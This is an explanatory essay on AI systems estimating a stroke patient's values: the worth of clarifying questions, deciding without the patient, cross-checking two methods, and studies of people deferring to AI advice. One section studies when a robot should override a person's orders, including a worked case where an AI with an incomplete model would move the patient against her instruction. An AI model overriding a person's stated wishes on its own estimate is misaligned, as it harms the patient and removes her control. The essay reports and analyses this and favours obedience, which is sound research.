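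Participants preferred the corrected model's summary of their preferences in every group that made corrections, even the film group, whose corrections did not improve accuracy. People may therefore endorse a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the alternative. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants judged summaries made with a fairly high m, while the accuracy figures come from a later analysis that mostly selected a lower one. A high m keeps the summary close to what the person has just said, which may be why people liked it.

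The patient's corrections would have been most useful for attributes that her choices could not separate. If her profile wrongly listed company as unimportant to her, for example, she could have corrected it. But she could also have removed a true but unflattering sentence, such as one about preferring her own comfort to leaving her daughter money. The hospital should treat a correction as further evidence and check whether it improves predictions of held-out choices.

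### What an answer is worth

Testing may show that an estimate is sound but still uncertain, and the AI then has to decide whether to act on it or ask the person first. Suppose the patient has given only her one interview answer, which left q with the probabilities below. She now has to choose between three years at home and eight years in care.

| Value of q | Probability | Worth of 3 years at home | Worth of 8 years in care | Better option |
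|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 3 | 2 | Home |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 4 | Care |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 3 | 6 | Care |

On average, care is worth about 3.15 years at home (using unrounded probabilities), so it is slightly better than home. An AI that acted only on the most likely value of q would choose home, because it would ignore how much she would gain from care if q is higher.

If the AI could learn q for certain, it would choose home in the first row and care in the other two. The expected result would be about 3.70, so an answer is worth up to 0.55 years at home, or between six and seven months. A shorter calculation gives the same figure. Choosing care is a mistake only if q is 0.25, which has a probability of 0.55, and she would then lose one year. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls this quantity expected regret and proposes that people ask a clarifying question when it is large.

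A real answer is worth less because she might make a mistake. Suppose the AI asks whether she would prefer four years at home or ten in care. If she says home, the AI switches to home, and if she says care, it stays with care. The expected result is about 3.50, so the question is worth 0.35 years at home, or about four months, which is far more than a minute of her time. The general rule is

net value of asking = expected result after the answer - expected result of acting now - cost of asking

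The AI should ask the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise act. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can be valuable because it changes what the AI is authorised to do. For instance, a hospital may need a patient's consent even when it is sure what she will say.

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the AI's confidence is below a threshold, but this ignores the stakes. If the choice were between three weeks at home and eight weeks in care, the probabilities would be the same, but a perfect answer would be worth only about four days. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules using language models that guessed animals, diagnosed illnesses, recommended flights and shopped online. A correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, and the paper's method kept asking about illnesses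 for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each condition. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At the highest penalty in one test, it scored -0.96, while a program that never asked anything scored 0. The calculation is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, which were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

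Without a calculation of this kind, language models don't seem to ask at the right times. Forethought found that chatbots often gave detailed advice on important decisions when they could have recognised that they lacked the necessary context. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer. The paper's system, REVOIR, satisfied 56 to 59% of simulated users' preferences about household tasks, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

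REVOIR also accounts for whether the user could correct a wrong action afterwards. If so, acting first may be better than asking. A trial stay in care would let the patient go home if care turned out to be the wrong choice. Suppose her reactions would reliably show whether she was better off there, and going home again would reduce the result by the equivalent of 0.2 years. The trial then has an expected result of about 3.59, better than committing to care now or asking the question about four years and ten.

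### When nobody can answer

After the stroke, asking the patient has no value, however uncertain the AI is. Her daughter may still be able to help. If she could identify the better option 68% of the time, the average accuracy of surrogates, her answer would raise the expected result from 3.15 to 3.30. That gain is worth nearly eight weeks at home, but only if her mistakes are unrelated to those already in the estimate. A letter or an old conversation could be worth more, especially if it included the patient's reasons.

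If no such evidence exists, the AI has to recommend the option with the highest expected value, and should favour one that the hospital can reverse. It should also state how close the decision was. Here it would recommend care, although there is a 55% chance that home is better for her. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to start with a trial stay and watch how she responded.

### Following instructions or overriding them

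Some patients leave instructions that conflict with the AI's estimate of their values. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this conflict with a mathematical model. A person gives a robot a series of orders and sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers her values from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. The researchers measured

advantage of autonomy = average value of the robot's actions - average value of the actions she ordered

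They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, this advantage is never negative. It is positive if she makes mistakes, because many orders together reveal her values better than any single order does. If she never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding her, but it also learns her values more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

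This result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them disobeyed too often, and the person could have been better off with a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still eventually reached the full advantage. Including company in the model is therefore safer when a developer doesn't know whether it matters to the patient.

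Suppose that before the stroke, q was known to be 0.5 and the patient told the AI to keep her at home for three years rather than move her into care for eight. If only years and places matter to her, care is worth 8 × 0.5 = 4 and home is worth 3, so overriding her gains her 1. But if her neighbours' company adds 0.5 to the value of each year at home, home is worth 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so overriding her costs her 0.5. If the two explanations start out equally likely, care is better by 0.25 on average.

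But her instruction is evidence about whether company matters to her. With b at 1, she would give it 27% of the time if company didn't matter and 62% of the time if it did. The probability that company matters rises from 50% to 70%, and home becomes the better option by about 0.05. An AI whose model left out company could not make this correction, so it would treat her instruction as a mistake and move her.

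Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each order, it finds the values that would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action if the person held those values. A model with the right features should nearly always pass, since it only has to explain one order at a time. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

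The simulated people made random mistakes, so the results don't cover someone whose orders all come from the same fear. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. Under that approach, if the patient had once said that she never wanted to live in a care home, the hospital would need a specific reason to go against her wishes, such as evidence that she wrongly believed residents had to share bedrooms, and a higher score from the AI's utility function wouldn't be enough.

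### When the two methods disagree

A hospital that used both preference elicitation and persona matching could compare their recommendations. Suppose the patient's utility function favours care but a persona matched to her letters chooses home. The letters may have led the persona to give weight to her neighbours, whom the utility function leaves out. Or the persona may be following a stereotype about elderly widows. To distinguish these explanations, a developer could tell the persona that the neighbours have moved away and ask again. If it now chooses care, the utility function probably needs another attribute. If it still chooses home, the developer could check whether a persona given only her age and sex does the same.

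Disagreement between the methods is a useful warning because at least one must be wrong. If there are two options and both methods are right 70% of the time, each has only an even chance of being right when they disagree. Asking the patient or her daughter is then more valuable. The Guardian Angels proposal uses disagreement between copies of one model in a similar way.

Agreement is harder to interpret because it depends on how many errors the methods share. In the middle row of the table, both methods are wrong about the same 20% of decisions and make independent errors on the rest.

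| Errors of the two methods | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 84% |
| Mostly shared | 83% | 74% |
| Identical | 100% | 70% |

Both methods are likely to make the same errors if they learn from the same answers. If the patient chose home out of fear every time the interview asked, both would recommend home, and their agreement would show only that they used the same data. They could also share a bias if one language model wrote the interview questions and played the persona. Agreement would be better evidence if the utility function came from her choices, the persona came from letters she wrote for other reasons, and a different language model played the persona.

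### Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Hospitals might hope that doctors and relatives will notice when the AI is wrong. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the United Kingdom on how people respond to AI advice about everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone promises to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

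In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that a philosopher had. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. This effect was not significantly different when participants were told the advice came from a philosopher, even though they rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

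The second experiment tested whether people give less weight to an adviser that has already given them bad advice. Each of 490 participants answered a dilemma, then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told one participant to deal with idle teammates through daily interpretive dance. On a scale from -50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at -33 on average and the helpful version's at 38. Everyone then read sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and answered the dilemma again. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, and the chatbot's earlier performance had no significant effect on how persuasive the advice was. The experiment had no group that received no advice, so some of that movement may have been ordinary fluctuation.

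In the third experiment, a helpful chatbot gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. Answers became about 8 points more selfish across the first two groups, with no significant difference between them. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points less selfish, which the researchers had not predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, move towards it because the AI recommended it.

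These shifts are modest, and the dilemmas were about how a person should treat others, not about what a particular patient would want. But relatives and doctors may find it even harder to check a claim about someone else's values than a claim about keeping a promise. If the AI explained that the patient should go into care because she had always put safety first, her daughter might accept this even if the estimate had confused safety with independence. The daughter would be more likely to object to an obvious factual error. The hospital also could not assume that the daughter would become more careful after earlier mistakes, or that low trust in AI would protect her from its influence.

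Asking people to approve the AI's recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard. The hospital could instead ask the daughter and the doctor to write down what they think the patient would want, and why, before they see the AI's answer. It could also give staff practice cases in which it knows some of the recommendations are wrong, and measure how often they catch the errors. If staff approved most of the wrong recommendations, their approval in a real case would add little evidence beyond the AI's estimate.
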